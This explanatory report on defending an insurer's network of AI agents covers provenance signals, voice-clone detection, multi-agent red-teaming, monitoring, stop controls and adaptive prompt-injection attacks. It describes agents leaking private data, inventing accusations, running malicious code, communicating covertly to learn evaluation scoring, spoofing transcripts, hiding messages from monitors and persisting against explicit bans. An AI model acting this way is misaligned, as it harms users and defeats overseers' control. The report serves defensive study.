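The instructions let through 51% of unsafe tasks with an injected order and 86% of those without one. This fits the argument that filtering orders doesn't prevent false beliefs, but all 1,000 tasks without an injected order came from one collection of risky tool calls. VPI-Bench, the only set of attacks built on screenshots, supplied 306 of the 4,805 unsafe tasks, and the instructions let through 17% of those 306. The study is therefore better evidence about agents' unsupported claims in general than about misread pictures.

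The insurer might prefer to have another model review each payment. GPT-5.4 approved 99% of unsafe actions in this role, and the best of four improved versions still approved 79%. These results probably understate how well models can review actions, because the same model with different instructions blocked all 40 ordinary unsafe actions in another test and 23 of 30 designed to fool it. It did worst when the user named a plausible but untrusted website, such as edison-billing.com, approving four of those six actions. A list of approved payees would have stopped them.

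### Why two checkers may amount to one

If one checker wrongly approves 1% of false totals, another approves 2%, and their errors are independent, both are wrong only 0.01 × 0.02 = 0.02% of the time. If every invoice that fools the more accurate checker also fools the other, the rate stays at 1%. The study's formula assumes that every pair of checkers is independent, but that isn't enough with three or more. Three checkers that each err 10% of the time could be independent in pairs and still all fail together 1% of the time, instead of 0.1%.

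The checkers in the study also don't all have to approve. For facts about a source, the rule requires one checker to report that the source is trustworthy and none to report the opposite, so a checker that finds nothing doesn't affect the result. When the rule used only one checker, 40% of the attacks based on false beliefs got through, compared with none when it used all three.

It is hardest to make checkers independent when the attacker made everything they examine. A browser builds both the screenshot and the accessibility tree from a web page's code, so whoever writes the code shapes what all three checkers read. When Zhang and colleagues attacked two unrepaired checkers together, all 100 attempts succeeded. None of 300 joint attacks succeeded against repaired checkers, but the formula for independent errors no longer applies when an attacker controls the code, the picture and the record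 of where the page came from.

A PDF invoice has the same weakness. One checker can read the text stored in the file while another reads the page as a picture. A mismatch would expose a forgery, but the two versions will match if the forger puts 1,900 euros in both. Comparing the invoice with the repair shop's earlier estimate helps against a customer who alters the total, but not against a dishonest shop, which wrote both documents. The insurer needs at least one source that the suspect can't change, such as its own list of accounts or an inspector's visit.

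### What a file's origin can prove

An invoice can pass all these checks even if the damage in the accompanying photo came from an image generator. The checkers confirm what the file shows, but the insurer also needs to know how it was made. Several signals can help, but none proves that the pictured event happened.

| Signal | What a positive result supports | What can remove or weaken it |
|---|---|---|
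| Signed content record | The holder of a certain key made these statements about the file | Screenshots, resizing, format changes, most uploads |
| Watermark in a picture | A particular company's AI made or edited it | Heavy editing, deliberate removal |
| Watermark in speech | A particular company's AI generated it | Processing by another speech model |
| Watermark in text | A particular model probably wrote or reworded part of it | Paraphrasing, translation, short excerpts |
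| Verdict of an AI detector | The file resembles the AI output the detector learned from | New generators, changes designed to fool it |

The main standard for signed records comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group. A camera or editing program writes statements about how it made or changed a file, adds a fingerprint computed from the file's contents, and signs the result. Software can then detect later changes to the protected parts. But a camera can correctly sign a photo of a forged invoice. Young, Vaughan and colleagues (2026) at Microsoft, which helped found the coalition, stress in *Media Integrity and Authentication* that a valid record doesn't make the content true.

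In *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media*, Golaszewski, Krawetz and colleagues (2026) changed the location in a photo from a Google Pixel 10 Pro. A checking program displayed the false location without a warning because the phone had stored it outside the protected part of the file. They could also replace the time of signing. An insurer that relies on either the location or the signing time could accept an old photo as evidence of yesterday's accident.

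Programs that check signatures also disagree about which are valid. After someone used a Nikon camera to sign an AI-generated image, Nikon revoked the camera's certificate in November 2025. Months later, Adobe's program still reported the signature as valid, while another program reported it as invalid. Some records become impossible to verify when certificates expire, which is a problem for disputes that last years. Golaszewski and colleagues advise against relying on C2PA for legal evidence or financial disclosures. The January 2026 version of the standard adopted some of their suggestions, but the April version addressed none of their remaining concerns.

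### How the signals disappear along a chain

Converting each upload on arrival ensures that models and employees receive the same picture, but it also breaks the signed record's link to that picture. Nemecek, He and colleagues (2026) explain in *Authenticated Contradictions from Desynchronized Provenance and Watermarking* that any re-encoding invalidates the fingerprint, even if the picture looks the same. The insurer should therefore check the original with ordinary software before converting it. It can store the result and a digest of the original in its own log, and link both to the converted copy. Once the photo model turns the picture into a written report, only this log still connects the report to the signature.

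A missing record is very weak evidence of dishonesty, because honest customers also lose records when they send a screenshot or use an app that removes them. *From Forensics to Ecosystems* (2026) points out that treating missing records as suspicious would discourage people from deleting them only if nearly all honest content had one. Only some cameras and phones attach them today. The insurer could instead ask customers to take photos in its own app, which signs them immediately. Young and colleagues consider this kind of signing relatively practical on current phones, though it can't rule out a photo of another screen.

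Watermarks are part of the picture or sound itself and survive some conversions that break a signed record. OpenAI adds Google's SynthID watermark to its images and, since July 2026, to supported audio. A company can send a file to OpenAI's checking service to learn whether it contains one of OpenAI's signals. According to OpenAI's *Content provenance*, a negative result doesn't rule out that an AI model, OpenAI's or another, generated the file. An earlier survey cited by Nemecek and colleagues found adequate watermarks in only 38% of AI image generators, so a forger can choose from many generators without them.

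A signed record and a watermark can also contradict each other. Nemecek and colleagues took watermarked AI images and signed them with a record that mentioned an edit but not AI, and both signals passed their own checks. A rule that compared the two classified all 3,500 test images correctly, including compressed and cropped ones. The researchers had added the watermarks themselves and didn't try to remove them, so the result doesn't show how well the rule would work against an attacker who did. The rule is still easy to adopt. If a photo has a valid record that doesn't mention AI but also has an AI watermark, an employee should review the claim.

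Many speech generators use a neural codec, which turns sound into a compact series of numbers and rebuilds it from them. *Latent Audio Watermarking for Robustness to Neural Codec Resynthesis* (2026) explains that this can remove a watermark, because codecs discard what listeners don't need and a watermark consists of changes they don't notice. Marked speech may therefore lose its watermark when a voice agent receives it and passes on a rebuilt version. *CRAW* (Chernin and Fetaya, 2026) and *Cross-Codec Robustness in Speech Watermarking* (Juvela, 2026) report watermarks that survive codecs better, but these help only if the companies that generate speech adopt them.

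Text marks can mislead in the opposite direction. Claude models launched since August 2, 2026 mark the text they write, including through the interface that companies use to build agents, according to Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content*. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic To Watermark Text And Files Generated By Claude AI* (2026) reports that the mark can also appear on text that Claude only translated, proofread or summarised. An honest customer's letter may therefore look AI-generated if Claude translated it. If the insurer's photo model is a version of Claude, the mark on its damage report shows which model handled the words, but the facts still come from the customer's photo.

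### Detecting fakes that carry no mark

Detectors look for traces that AI generators leave unintentionally. For images and video, Young and colleagues estimate that detectors are about 95% accurate when the generator is known and nobody has tried to fool the detector. Off-the-shelf image detectors scored below 70% on difficult tests, and in some studies of deliberate attacks, detectors caught fewer than 30% of the fakes. A detector's "authentic" verdict is therefore poor evidence that a claim photo is real if a determined forger could have made it.

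Cloned voices are a more direct threat to the insurer's account checks. *Securing AI Agents in Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026) notes that current systems can copy a voice from a few seconds of speech, so a voicemail greeting may be enough. A caller using a clone of a customer's voice could ask the insurer to pay that customer's next claim into a different account.

The usual defence combines two tests. Speaker verification measures whether the caller sounds like the customer, and a spoofing detector looks for signs of artificial speech. Speaker verification is of little use alone, because a voice clone is made to sound like the customer. Developers often set it to accept only one wrong speaker in 10,000, but that rate is for other people using their own voices. Savelyeva, Perunova and colleagues (2026) explored whether one audio model can do both jobs and explain its verdict in *Large Audio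 Language Models for Spoofing-Aware Speaker Verification*, and found several ways to reach competitive results. For the insurer, a narrow detector that returns only a score has an advantage, because a model that understands the caller's words may also follow instructions in them.

Having people check recordings is not a dependable backup. In *Eroding Trust in Real Speech*, Müller and Choong (2026) collected 35,532 judgements from 1,768 listeners on recordings that included the output of 138 speech systems. The listeners recognised 71.2% of the fakes, about the same share as in a similar 2021 study, but accepted only 64.1% of the real recordings as real, down from 72.7%. Fakes from commercial services were the hardest to recognise, at 61.3%.

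The researchers' own detector was right 94.5% of the time. Their summary describes this as its minimum across all conditions, but its accuracy fell to about 84% on two families of systems, including the language-model type now common in open-source speech generation. They also warn that detectors often fail on systems missing from their training data. *Audio Deepfake Detection in the Age of Advanced Text-to-Speech models* (2026) describes a much larger drop. On fakes collected from real use in 2024, a standard measure of detector quality fell by about half, and half of a perfect score on that measure is no better than guessing. The same paper notes that there is little research on live audio, which is what the insurer receives.

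More recent scores are higher. *Neural Defend Ranks #1 in Global Audio Deepfake Detection Benchmark* (2026) cites an October 2026 comparison in which 13 systems exceeded 95%. However, the paper promotes one of the competing products, and a benchmark score doesn't show how a system handles audio from a phone line or a newly released generator.

If five of the insurer's 1,000 daily calls used a cloned voice, a detector that is right 94.5% of the time on both real and cloned voices would catch about five clones and also flag about 55 genuine customers. Employees as accurate as the listeners would suspect about 357 genuine customers and miss one or two clones.

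An insurer should never treat a voice match as proof that a new account number is genuine. The customer can confirm the change in the insurer's app, or an employee can call the customer back on the number already in the policy record. The insurer should also refuse to change that phone number during the same call, because the caller could otherwise redirect the confirmation to their own phone.

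## Testing and watching a live network of agents

An agent can check its facts, refuse hostile instructions and pass every test when run alone, but still fail once it exchanges messages with other agents. Suppose the insurer connects its coordinator over A2A to the agents of 40 repair shops, so they can agree on dates and prices without involving an employee. Each shop's agent works for a different owner, keeps its own memory and chooses whom to contact. The insurer's chain is now part of a network, and nobody can list in advance every route a message might take.

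### Why agents that pass alone can fail together

An attack on a network of agents has many chances to succeed. Suppose each agent refuses a certain hostile message 99% of the time. If the message reaches 100 such agents and their failures are independent, the chance that at least one complies is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. That agent may then pass the message on, and the others will receive it from another agent in the network instead of from outside. Agents that run on the same model tend to fail on the same messages, so the chance of any failure would be lower than 63%, but a failure would involve more agents at once.

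Steps that look harmless individually can also cause harm together. For example, one agent might ask another about its work, summarise the reply and send the summary to whoever assigned the task. Together, these steps could leak a customer's medical details, but a tester who examines each step separately would find nothing wrong.

Time also matters in testing, because live agents act on notes and contacts they have collected over weeks. *AgentCanary* (2026) tested attacks that unfold over several sessions through seemingly harmless operations. Claude Opus 4.6 did best, with unsafe outcomes in 24.7% of cases, and GLM-4.7-Flash did worst, with 74.0%. Seven of the twelve models had unsafe outcomes in more than 50% of cases.

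### Attacks on a platform with more than 100 agents

Microsoft Research's *Red-teaming a network of agents* (April 2026) describes attacks on a live internal platform where more than 100 agents acted for different people. The agents ran on GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and versions of GPT-5, which newer models have since replaced. A timer activated each agent every few minutes. The agents could post in a forum, send private messages, pay each other and trade goods, and they had already accumulated weeks of conversations. The platform already had some protections, including limits on tool use and a reputation score based on other agents' votes.

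In one attack, the researchers sent a single agent a message disguised as a game, with a request to hand over private data from its owner's wallet and forward the message to another agent. All six agents in the test group did so. The message then returned to the first agent and kept circulating for more than twelve minutes, until the agents reached their action limits. By then it had triggered more than 100 model calls, which the platform billed to the agents' owners. That averages about 17 calls per agent, which might not look unusual in any one agent's log.

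A follow-up article, *Whimsical Strategies Break AI Agents* (Huang, Payne and colleagues, 2026), puts the number of agents reached at more than 100. The original account gives six, so the larger figure is probably the number of model calls or the size of the platform. The test therefore doesn't show how far the message would have spread among the other agents.

The researchers also started a smear campaign without posting anything themselves. They got one agent to accuse another of suspicious behaviour in the forum, then nudged a few others to support the claim. The post drew 299 comments from 42 agents. The accuser wrote 108 of them, and the other 41 agents averaged fewer than five each. Some agents invented evidence, such as a claim that the accused agent had been probing for access permissions. One agent objected and received more downvotes than upvotes. The platform made agents wait 30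 minutes between posts, but this did not stop the attack because it needed only one post and spread through the comments.

Checking a claim with other agents didn't always help. In another attack, the researchers registered three agents with official-sounding names. Each told the targeted agents about the same invented audit and named the other two as independent auditors who could confirm it. One target, which received all three messages within eight seconds, replied with the names of five contacts and summaries of its private conversations with them. Another added the attacker's text to its standing instructions. Some agents refused, and one wrote that "a chorus is not a credential." Microsoft Research reports that many agents complied but gives no success rate.

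The most difficult attack to trace used an unsuspecting go-between. The researchers told one agent that it was another agent's "onboarding buddy" and should ask about the other agent's setup. The go-between wrote its own friendly questionnaire instead of forwarding the message, so no trace of the attacker reached the target. Over five messages, the target disclosed its owner's disability accommodation, medical schedule, preferred pharmacy and emergency contact, which the go-between reported to the attacker. Signing each message would have proved only that the go-between had written the questionnaire.

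A few agents became more cautious without being told to. One began posting warnings about suspicious content. Another wrote a privacy manifesto that became one of the forum's top posts, and other agents later used its wording to refuse attacks that had worked before. This is encouraging, but the smear campaign spread in much the same way, and the insurer can't choose which of the two its agents will adopt.

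These results are all case studies, so they show what can happen but not how often. Huang and colleagues add that Claude Sonnet 4.5 was nearly immune to prompt injection in an earlier simulated marketplace, while GPT-5 struggled on the larger platform. The two tests used different models, so the network may not explain the whole difference.

### Finding attacks that people would not try

A tester can't write a separate attack for every path through a network, so one answer is to employ more testers. In *Agents of Chaos*, twenty researchers spent two weeks trying to break live agents that had memory, email and chat. They tried prompt injection, impersonation and exhausting the agents' resources.

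Human testers tend to try tricks that might fool a human. Huang and colleagues therefore had a language model turn 2,500 Wikipedia articles into about 30,000 negotiation tactics, many of them absurd. In one, a buyer cites an invented treaty that caps the price of coffee beans. In 1,000 negotiations between two copies of GPT-5.1 without these tactics, neither side accepted a loss. When the buyer used them, the seller sometimes sold below its own valuation.

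A repair shop's agent could similarly invent a rule that sets a minimum price for a door and cite it to the insurer's coordinator. The tester can generate thousands of such claims and run them against the coordinator overnight. To defend against them, the insurer can set a maximum price per part in ordinary software, which applies however convincing the claim is.

### What pictures and sound would change

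The messages in Microsoft's attacks were text. Unlike the reworded messages in *AgentWorm*, a picture can pass through many agents unchanged, although resizing or compression may destroy what an attacker has hidden in it.

Pictures are harder to trace than text. An operator can find copies of a text by searching for an unusual phrase, but a picture's file hash changes whenever the file is converted. The operator also needs a fingerprint based on the picture's appearance, which stays similar after small changes. An attacker can try to alter the picture enough to defeat this fingerprint too.

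An attack could start faster with sound, because one loudspeaker can reach every voice agent in a room at once. Pictures could make a false consensus more convincing. If three agents each send a differently cropped copy of the same forged photo, the coordinator may treat the copies as three independent pieces of evidence. Agents caught in a loop would probably also cost more to run if they exchange pictures, since a picture can add hundreds or thousands of tokens to each call.

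Microsoft Research tested none of this, and earlier simulations of infectious images used small open models that only chatted. *Hidden in Memory* (2026) included image files in some of its 200 test workspaces, but the attacker's goal was in a text file that served as the agent's memory. No one yet knows how fast a hostile picture or recording would spread among current agents with real tools, and the insurer can find out only for its own network.

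### Eight simulated towns

Emergence AI, a New York company that develops agents, ran a longer test in the summer of 2026. It built eight identical simulated towns with ten agents each, according to Qubit's *Több AI-ágenst összezártak egy szimulált városban, mire azok felgyújtották a bankot* (2026) ("They locked several AI agents in a simulated town, and the agents set fire to the bank"). The agents had more than 120 tools that let them vote, run code and transfer money. In each of seven towns, all the agents used a single model, such as Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 or Gemini 3.5 Flash. The eighth town had a mixture of models.

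Most of the towns ran for 16 days. Inc. Russia reports that the mixed town ran for 21 days and that the Grok 4.3 town ended on the fourth day because its agents ran out of the energy they needed to survive. The Grok 4.3 town barely lasted until the first of the researchers' three attacks, but it is still counted in the often repeated result that none of the eight towns resisted all three.

In that first attack, the agents received messages that either led to a malicious web page or contained its instructions. In all seven remaining towns, agents recognised the danger and warned others, but some used the content anyway. An agent in the Gemini town ran code from the page to increase its own balance, and the town's money ended up in the attacker's accounts. In the Mistral town, three agents saved the malicious code in their long-term notes as valuable technical documentation. No town removed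 the traces afterwards.

About 46 hours after the attack ended, an agent in the Gemini town tried to open the malicious address again, but the page was offline by then. Techno-Science points out that someone checking immediately after the attack could have concluded that the problem was over. It describes the address as part of the agents' memory, while Qubit reports that the agent found it in an old message. After an attack, the insurer should therefore clean message archives as well as notes.

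The researchers next sent a false memo about a planned law that would shut down the towns. Agents in every remaining town acted on it before checking whether it was true. In the DeepSeek town, an agent published a correction after 2 hours and 45 minutes. Over the next five days, agents there still referred to the shutdown as a real threat more than 500 times, including 56 times by the agent that had published the correction.

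Finally, the researchers gave the agents a tool for searching each other's private notes and told them it came from a break-in. No agent in the GPT town used it to read another agent's notes, while nine agents in the Gemini town made 185 searches. One of the nine made 140 of them, which shows how much a single agent can affect a town's result. With only one town for each model, the experiment can't separate the model's influence from chance. Emergence also sells services based on the kind of external controls it recommends, although Qubit notes that the data are public.

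### Agents that were not supposed to communicate

In July 2026, a network of agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, while OpenAI was evaluating their cybersecurity skills. No outside attacker was involved. The evaluation organisation METR (2026) investigated how the agents, which were supposed to be isolated, had communicated through a shared message board. The agents seemed to be mainly trying to learn how OpenAI scored the evaluation.

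The investigators had more than 70,000 messages and files from the board and about 1,300 transcripts of individual agents' actions and reasoning. METR cautions that the volume made it difficult to find all the relevant activity. METR also found successful spoofing, or falsified content, in about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated, though always on a small scale. Redwood Research, a safety organisation that took part in the investigation, believes the published account omits important information because the investigators and OpenAI could not agree on how to describe it.

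OpenAI had assumed that the agents were isolated from each other. The insurer can test whether its own agents are isolated by giving one agent a code word and searching for it in everything the others read and write. Any place where one agent can write and another can read is a possible channel, including claim files, shared folders and file names. In the simulations for *Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026), the attack spread through shared files and memory between assistants that never communicated directly. Because the researchers arranged the sharing so that outbreaks would neither die out nor reach everyone too easily, the simulations can't show how likely an outbreak is in an ordinary company.

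Agents can also hide messages to each other from monitors, in content that looks ordinary.

### Logs that lead back to the source file

After a false payment, the insurer needs to find the file that caused it and everything else that file may have affected. The software around the agents should give every file, message, note and tool result an identifier. Whenever a model writes something, the software should record the identifiers of everything in the model's context. The agents should not be able to change these records, because they may falsify them, as the spoofed transcripts suggest.

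The table shows such a log for an invented claim.

| Record | What it is | What it came from |
|---|---|---|
| F1 | Photo as uploaded, with its digest | The customer |
| F2 | Photo after conversion | F1 |
| R1 | Damage report | F2 |
| E1 | Estimate from the repair shop's agent | Outside the insurer |
| D1 | Decision to pay 640 euros | R1, E1 and the policy record |
| N1 | Note in the claim file | D1 |
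| P1 | Bank transfer | D1 |

An employee who starts at the transfer can follow the last column back to the photo and the estimate. If the estimate turns out to be malicious, the employee can follow the same links forward to the decision, the transfer and the note.

The log shows what was in a model's context, but not which items influenced its decision. If the coordinator has read 30 items, the log links its decision to all 30. To narrow them down, the tester can repeat the decision in a test copy of the system, leaving out one item at a time and running each version several times. If the false payment disappears only when the estimate is missing, the estimate probably caused it. If two items could each cause the payment on their own, removing just one won't prevent it, so the tester may also need to remove items in groups.

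The insurer's log doesn't cover what happens inside other companies' systems. In Microsoft's go-between attack, the target's own records would have led only to the go-between. The insurer could require repair shops to keep similar logs and include the claim's identifier in every message they send about the claim. Because the logs contain customers' photos and bank details, they need restricted access and a deletion date.

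### Limits on hops and spending

A hop limit stops a message from being passed on after a set number of transfers. Ordinary software should count the hops, because an agent that rewrites a message could otherwise reset the count. When an agent combines several inputs, the count for its output should be one more than the highest count among them. In Microsoft's test, a limit of four would have kept the message from reaching all six agents and returning to the first.

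Hop limits work less well if each agent contacts many others. If every agent forwards a message to three new agents, the message can still reach 3 + 9 + 27 + 81 = 120 agents within a four-hop limit, more than the insurer's network contains. The insurer also needs to limit how many other agents each agent can contact in a given time. As in the spread equation for infectious images, reducing contacts can make an attack die out instead of growing.

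Limits on model calls should apply to the whole claim as well as to each agent. Suppose an ordinary claim takes 12 model calls, and 995 of the insurer's 1,000 daily claims need no more than 30. With a limit of 30 calls per claim, the software would stop a loop like the one at Microsoft long before it reached 100 calls, and employees would have to handle about five unusually complicated claims a day. Calls made for delegated tasks must count toward the claim's limit, or an agent could get around it by opening new tasks.

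The existing limit of 2,000 euros per claim doesn't protect the insurer if hundreds of claims go wrong at once. A limit on total payments per hour would, as long as the bank connection enforces it and no agent can change it.

### Quarantine for memory

When the insurer suspects an attack, it should block agents' access to the affected material but not delete it. Deletion would destroy evidence and probably some honest customers' records. The insurer can start with the notes, messages, saved files and settings listed in the log's forward links. It should then search for copies by wording and appearance, because an agent may have saved a picture again under a new name.

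The search program should stop returning quarantined items, and any summaries based on them should be quarantined too. A warning label is not enough, since the agents in the DeepSeek town kept treating the false memo as true even though a correction was available.

The insurer could also restore each agent's memory from a copy made before the attack. This is faster, but it removes every legitimate note written since then. If the attack began three days ago and the insurer handles 1,000 claims a day, the agents would lose their notes on up to 3,000 claims. The insurer could then add back the notes whose logged sources do not include suspicious content.

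Keeping hostile content out of long-term memory from the start is even better. New notes based on customers' files or other companies' messages can go into a temporary store, and ordinary software can copy only certain fields, such as the date and amount, to the permanent one. To test the quarantine, a tester puts a code word into a photo, lets the network run for a day, isolates everything linked to that photo, and then gives the agents tasks that would normally lead them to the code word. If it reappears, the quarantine has missed a copy.

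### A stop that does not depend on the agents

Agents receive an order to stop as another message, which they may or may not follow. In Emergence's Claude town, the agents decided they needed to contact people outside the simulation. They set up public channels and received replies from four real people. Inc. Russia reports that the agents kept pursuing this shared goal through four rounds of restrictions, including an explicit ban in their standing instructions. They gave it up only after the researchers closed off the means of contact. Messages between the agents then fell by about 81%, so closing one channel can also disrupt other work.

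The insurer's stop should therefore work outside the models. It should block the payment tool, cancel the agents' passwords and access keys, and hold all messages between agents. It also has to turn off timers like the ones on Microsoft's platform, which would otherwise restart the agents within minutes. Payments already on their way to the bank and tasks the agents have delegated to repair shops each need a separate procedure.

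To test the stop, the tester releases a harmless message into a copy of the network, where agents forward it to each other. The tester then orders the stop and measures the time until the last tool call. If the payment agent can make one payment a minute and the stop takes ten minutes, the insurer could lose almost 20,000 euros. The tester should also restart the network. If the message starts circulating again, it survived in a queue or in memory, and the stop would only pause a real attack.

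Some triggers should work automatically. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) notes that current institutions assume oversight at human speed is enough. Microsoft's message passed through six agents and circulated for twelve minutes, less time than an employee might need to read an alert and find a colleague with the authority to act. Software can suspend payments as soon as a limit is exceeded, and an employee can then decide whether to resume them.

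### Observation that lasts for days

The tester should first run the network without an attack to get a baseline, because agents' behavior changes over time even when nobody interferes. The tester should then run it again with the same claims and the attack added. The difference between the two runs is the best estimate of the attack's effect, and repeating both runs makes that estimate more reliable.

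Reading the agents' messages is not enough to detect trouble. Barkley (2026) reports in *AI agents lied, stole and voted to 'kill' peers in simulated experiment* that the agents in Emergence's towns developed a language that observers found hard to understand. In the GPT town, for example, "clean null" meant that an agent had looked for something and confirmed that it wasn't there. The insurer's monitoring software should also record who contacts whom, which content keeps reappearing, and which tools the agents use. It should raise an alarm if a message returns to an earlier sender, if two agents that have never worked together suddenly exchange many files, or if an agent changes its own instructions.

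When several agents confirm the same claim, the software should count independent sources rather than senders. If three shop agents confirm a new bank account but joined the network on the same day or rely on the same document, they should count as one source. An employee can then confirm the account with the shop directly, using contact details the insurer already has.

The 46-hour delay in the Gemini town is a single case, so the insurer can't use it to decide how long to watch. The observation period should cover the longest time agents normally go before rereading old material. If the coordinator reviews open claims every Monday, a three-day test could miss that review, but a test of at least eight days would include one. If agents may not reread a note for a year, the tester can move the clock forward in the test copy and reopen the old claims. After a real attack, the insurer should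 keep low limits on payments and contacts for at least as long as the observation period, and restart the count if any trace of the attack reappears.

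## Working out what a test result lets you claim

Suppose the insurer has split its coordinator into a planner and a reader, run its hostile photos and calls through a test copy of the chain, and found no false payments. Before the chain handles real money, someone has to decide how much that result proves. A small test can miss failures by chance, and even a large test can miss them if its attacks are weak.

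### What no failures in n trials means

If the true failure rate is p, the share of failures in a test of n independent trials varies around p with a standard deviation of √(p(1 − p)/n). In about 95% of tests, it falls within z = 1.96 standard deviations of p. The upper bound is the highest p for which a result of zero is still within that distance:

p = z√(p(1 − p)/n)

Squaring both sides and dividing by p gives p = z²(1 − p)/n. Solving for p gives the bound:

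p = z²/(n + z²)

The value of z² is about 3.84. None of 1,700 attacks got past the repaired checkers, so the bound is 3.84/1,703.84, or about 0.225%, which Zhang and colleagues give as 0.22%. If the true rate were that high, about 2% of tests this size would still have no successful attacks. A single successful attack would have raised the bound to 0.33%. To claim a rate below 0.1%, the insurer would need about 3,840 attacks with none successful.

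Only trials in which the failure could have occurred count towards n. The same study's bounds are therefore 2.7% for complete tasks, based on 140 unsafe tasks, and 4.3% for browser tasks, based on 85 unsafe tasks. Counting all 200 complete tasks and all 120 browser tasks would have given bounds of 1.9% and 3.1%, which are too low. The error is much larger when attacks are rare. If the insurer tests 1,000 claims and 50 of them contain an attack, the bound is 7.1%, but counting all 1,000 claims would give 0.4%. The 14-route study of added defences also used 50 hostile texts per route, too few to show that any one route is safe.

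The tester should also calculate a bound for each kind of attack, because a real attacker will use whichever kind works best. The 1,700 attacks consisted of 17 kinds with 100 examples each, which gives a bound of 3.7% for each kind. Zhang and colleagues use a one-sided version of the bound and report 2.6% for each kind, or 7.0% if all 17 bounds are to hold at once. If the 100 examples of a kind are nearly identical, they provide less evidence than 100 independent trials, and the true rate could be higher than these bounds.

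### What a small rate means after many attempts

If each attempt succeeds with probability p and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. If p is 0.2%, an attacker who makes 500 attempts has a 1 − 0.998⁵⁰⁰, or about 63%, chance of succeeding at least once. The attacker reaches a 50% chance after about 346 attempts.

The insurer could limit each customer to ten attempts, which would lower the chance to about 2% if the attacker can't open more accounts. Reducing the rate to 0.02% would lower the chance after 500 attempts to about 10%.

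At a 0.2% success rate, 500 attempts produce one success on average, which costs the insurer less than 2,000 euros. But an attacker who has found a photo that works can send it again, with a much better chance than 0.2%. The total loss therefore depends on how soon the insurer notices the first false payment and on its limit for total payments per hour.

### How often attackers try

Google's *AI threats in the wild* (April 2026) surveyed public web pages and provides some evidence of how often people attempt prompt injection. The researchers searched Common Crawl, an archive that adds 2 to 3 billion pages a month, for phrases typical of prompt injection. They then had Gemini judge whether the suspicious text was out of place, and checked the results by hand. Most of the initial matches were harmless, such as articles about prompt injection.

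Many of the real injections were pranks, attempts to make AI assistants recommend a business, or requests that AI systems stay away. A small number were meant to steal data, and some were meant to delete the user's files. The malicious ones were mostly unsophisticated, and Google saw little sign of the advanced methods researchers had published. But detections of malicious injections rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026.

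Google didn't publish the number of malicious pages, so the 32% increase could be a few pages or thousands. The survey left out most social media, could miss unusual wording, and searched only text, not pictures or recordings. It counted planted instructions, not how often an agent read or obeyed them. According to Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild*, the security company Forcepoint published its own evidence of real attacks in the same week.

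The insurer shouldn't apply a rate from public web pages to its insurance claims, because its attackers are customers who can profit directly. It could instead search a month of past photos, estimates and transcripts for text addressed to an AI system and have an employee review the matches. Even a very low count wouldn't rule out one determined customer making hundreds of attempts.

### Attacks that change until they work

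A bound based on fixed attacks doesn't apply to an adaptive attacker, however many trials the test includes. Testers write fixed attacks in advance and use them unchanged, while an adaptive attacker studies the defence, learns from each failure and tries again.

In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) used adaptive attacks to test twelve published defences. Their automated attacks proposed texts, scored the results and developed new texts from the most promising ones. One method calculated changes from the model's internals, another trained an attacking model by trial and error, and a third had a language model rewrite promising texts. The researchers chose the methods they thought most likely to defeat each defence and checked the successful attacks by hand. They also held a competition with more than 500 people.

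| How the defence works | Defence | Success of automated adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Extra instructions or markers | Spotlighting; Prompt Sandwiching | Over 95% for each |
| Extra instructions or markers | RPO, against jailbreaks | 98% |
| Training on known attacks | Circuit Breakers, against jailbreaks | 100% |
| Training on known attacks | StruQ | 100% |
| Training on known attacks | MetaSecAlign | 96% |
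| A separate filter | Protect AI; PromptGuard; Model Armor | Over 90% for each |
| A separate filter | PIGuard | 71% |
| A check hidden from the attacker | Data Sentinel | Bypassed in every case; over 80% accuracy on the attacker's task |
| A check hidden from the attacker | MELON | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knew the design |

Fixed attacks succeeded as little as 1% of the time against Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching, and 2% of the time against MetaSecAlign. The automated search succeeded in 69% of a selected set of scenarios, and the human participants together succeeded in all of them.

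These rates are for a strong attacker. Nasr and colleagues assumed the attacker had plenty of computing power, and their attack on the filters received each filter's confidence score, which the insurer's customers would never see. The tests used only text, and newer models have since replaced those tested. The defences also faced different tests, so the table can't be used to rank them. None of the twelve separates a planner from a reader as CaMeL does, so the results don't show that CaMeL would fail.

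### Newer defences and stronger attackers

Later studies have mostly confirmed that models can't reliably protect themselves. In *PISmith*, Yin, Geng and colleagues (2026) trained an attacking model that could see only the defended system's output, and found that leading defences were still vulnerable across 13 benchmarks. In *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026), an adaptive attacker tried to extract secrets from nine defence setups in more than 20,000 attacks. Every setup that relied on the model eventually failed. When ordinary software checked each answer before the user received it, nothing leaked in 15,000 attacks.

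If the trials had been independent, zero successful attacks would put an upper bound of about 0.03% on the success rate. But these attacks built on each other, so the formula doesn't strictly apply. The task also suits ordinary software, because such software can search for a known secret.

Several newer defences, including *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) and *CoER* (2026), train a model against an attacker that also learns. *CoER* tested every defence against the same trained attacker, though the attacker received feedback between attempts. *Mitigating Adaptive Attacks against Reasoning Models with Activation Consistency Training* (2026) used a harder test, training a new attacker for each model. *GPT-Red* (2026) is closest to the insurer's problem because its attacker also learns to put instructions into images, such as a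 poster or map that accompanies a search result.

Defences outside the model need adaptive tests too. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) proposes such a test for systems such as CaMeL, with 97 ordinary tasks and 629 attack cases. The attacker knows the policy and may try to fake where a value came from or persuade the person who approves actions. The insurer's tester should likewise try to get an employee to approve a false claim.

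In *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*, Kurakin, Karande and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind tested some of the newest models in November. Sixteen attacking agents shared notes and successful ideas while trying to make another agent call an unrelated tool. They had up to 320 attempts in each of 100 scenarios.

When Gemini 4 Argon was both attacker and target, the target resisted in 87% of scenarios after 150 attempts and in 66% after all 320. Gemini 3.8 Flash resisted in 34% after 150 attempts and in 10% after 320. The open-weight models Kimi K3, GLM-5.3 and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash each resisted in only 1% after 320.

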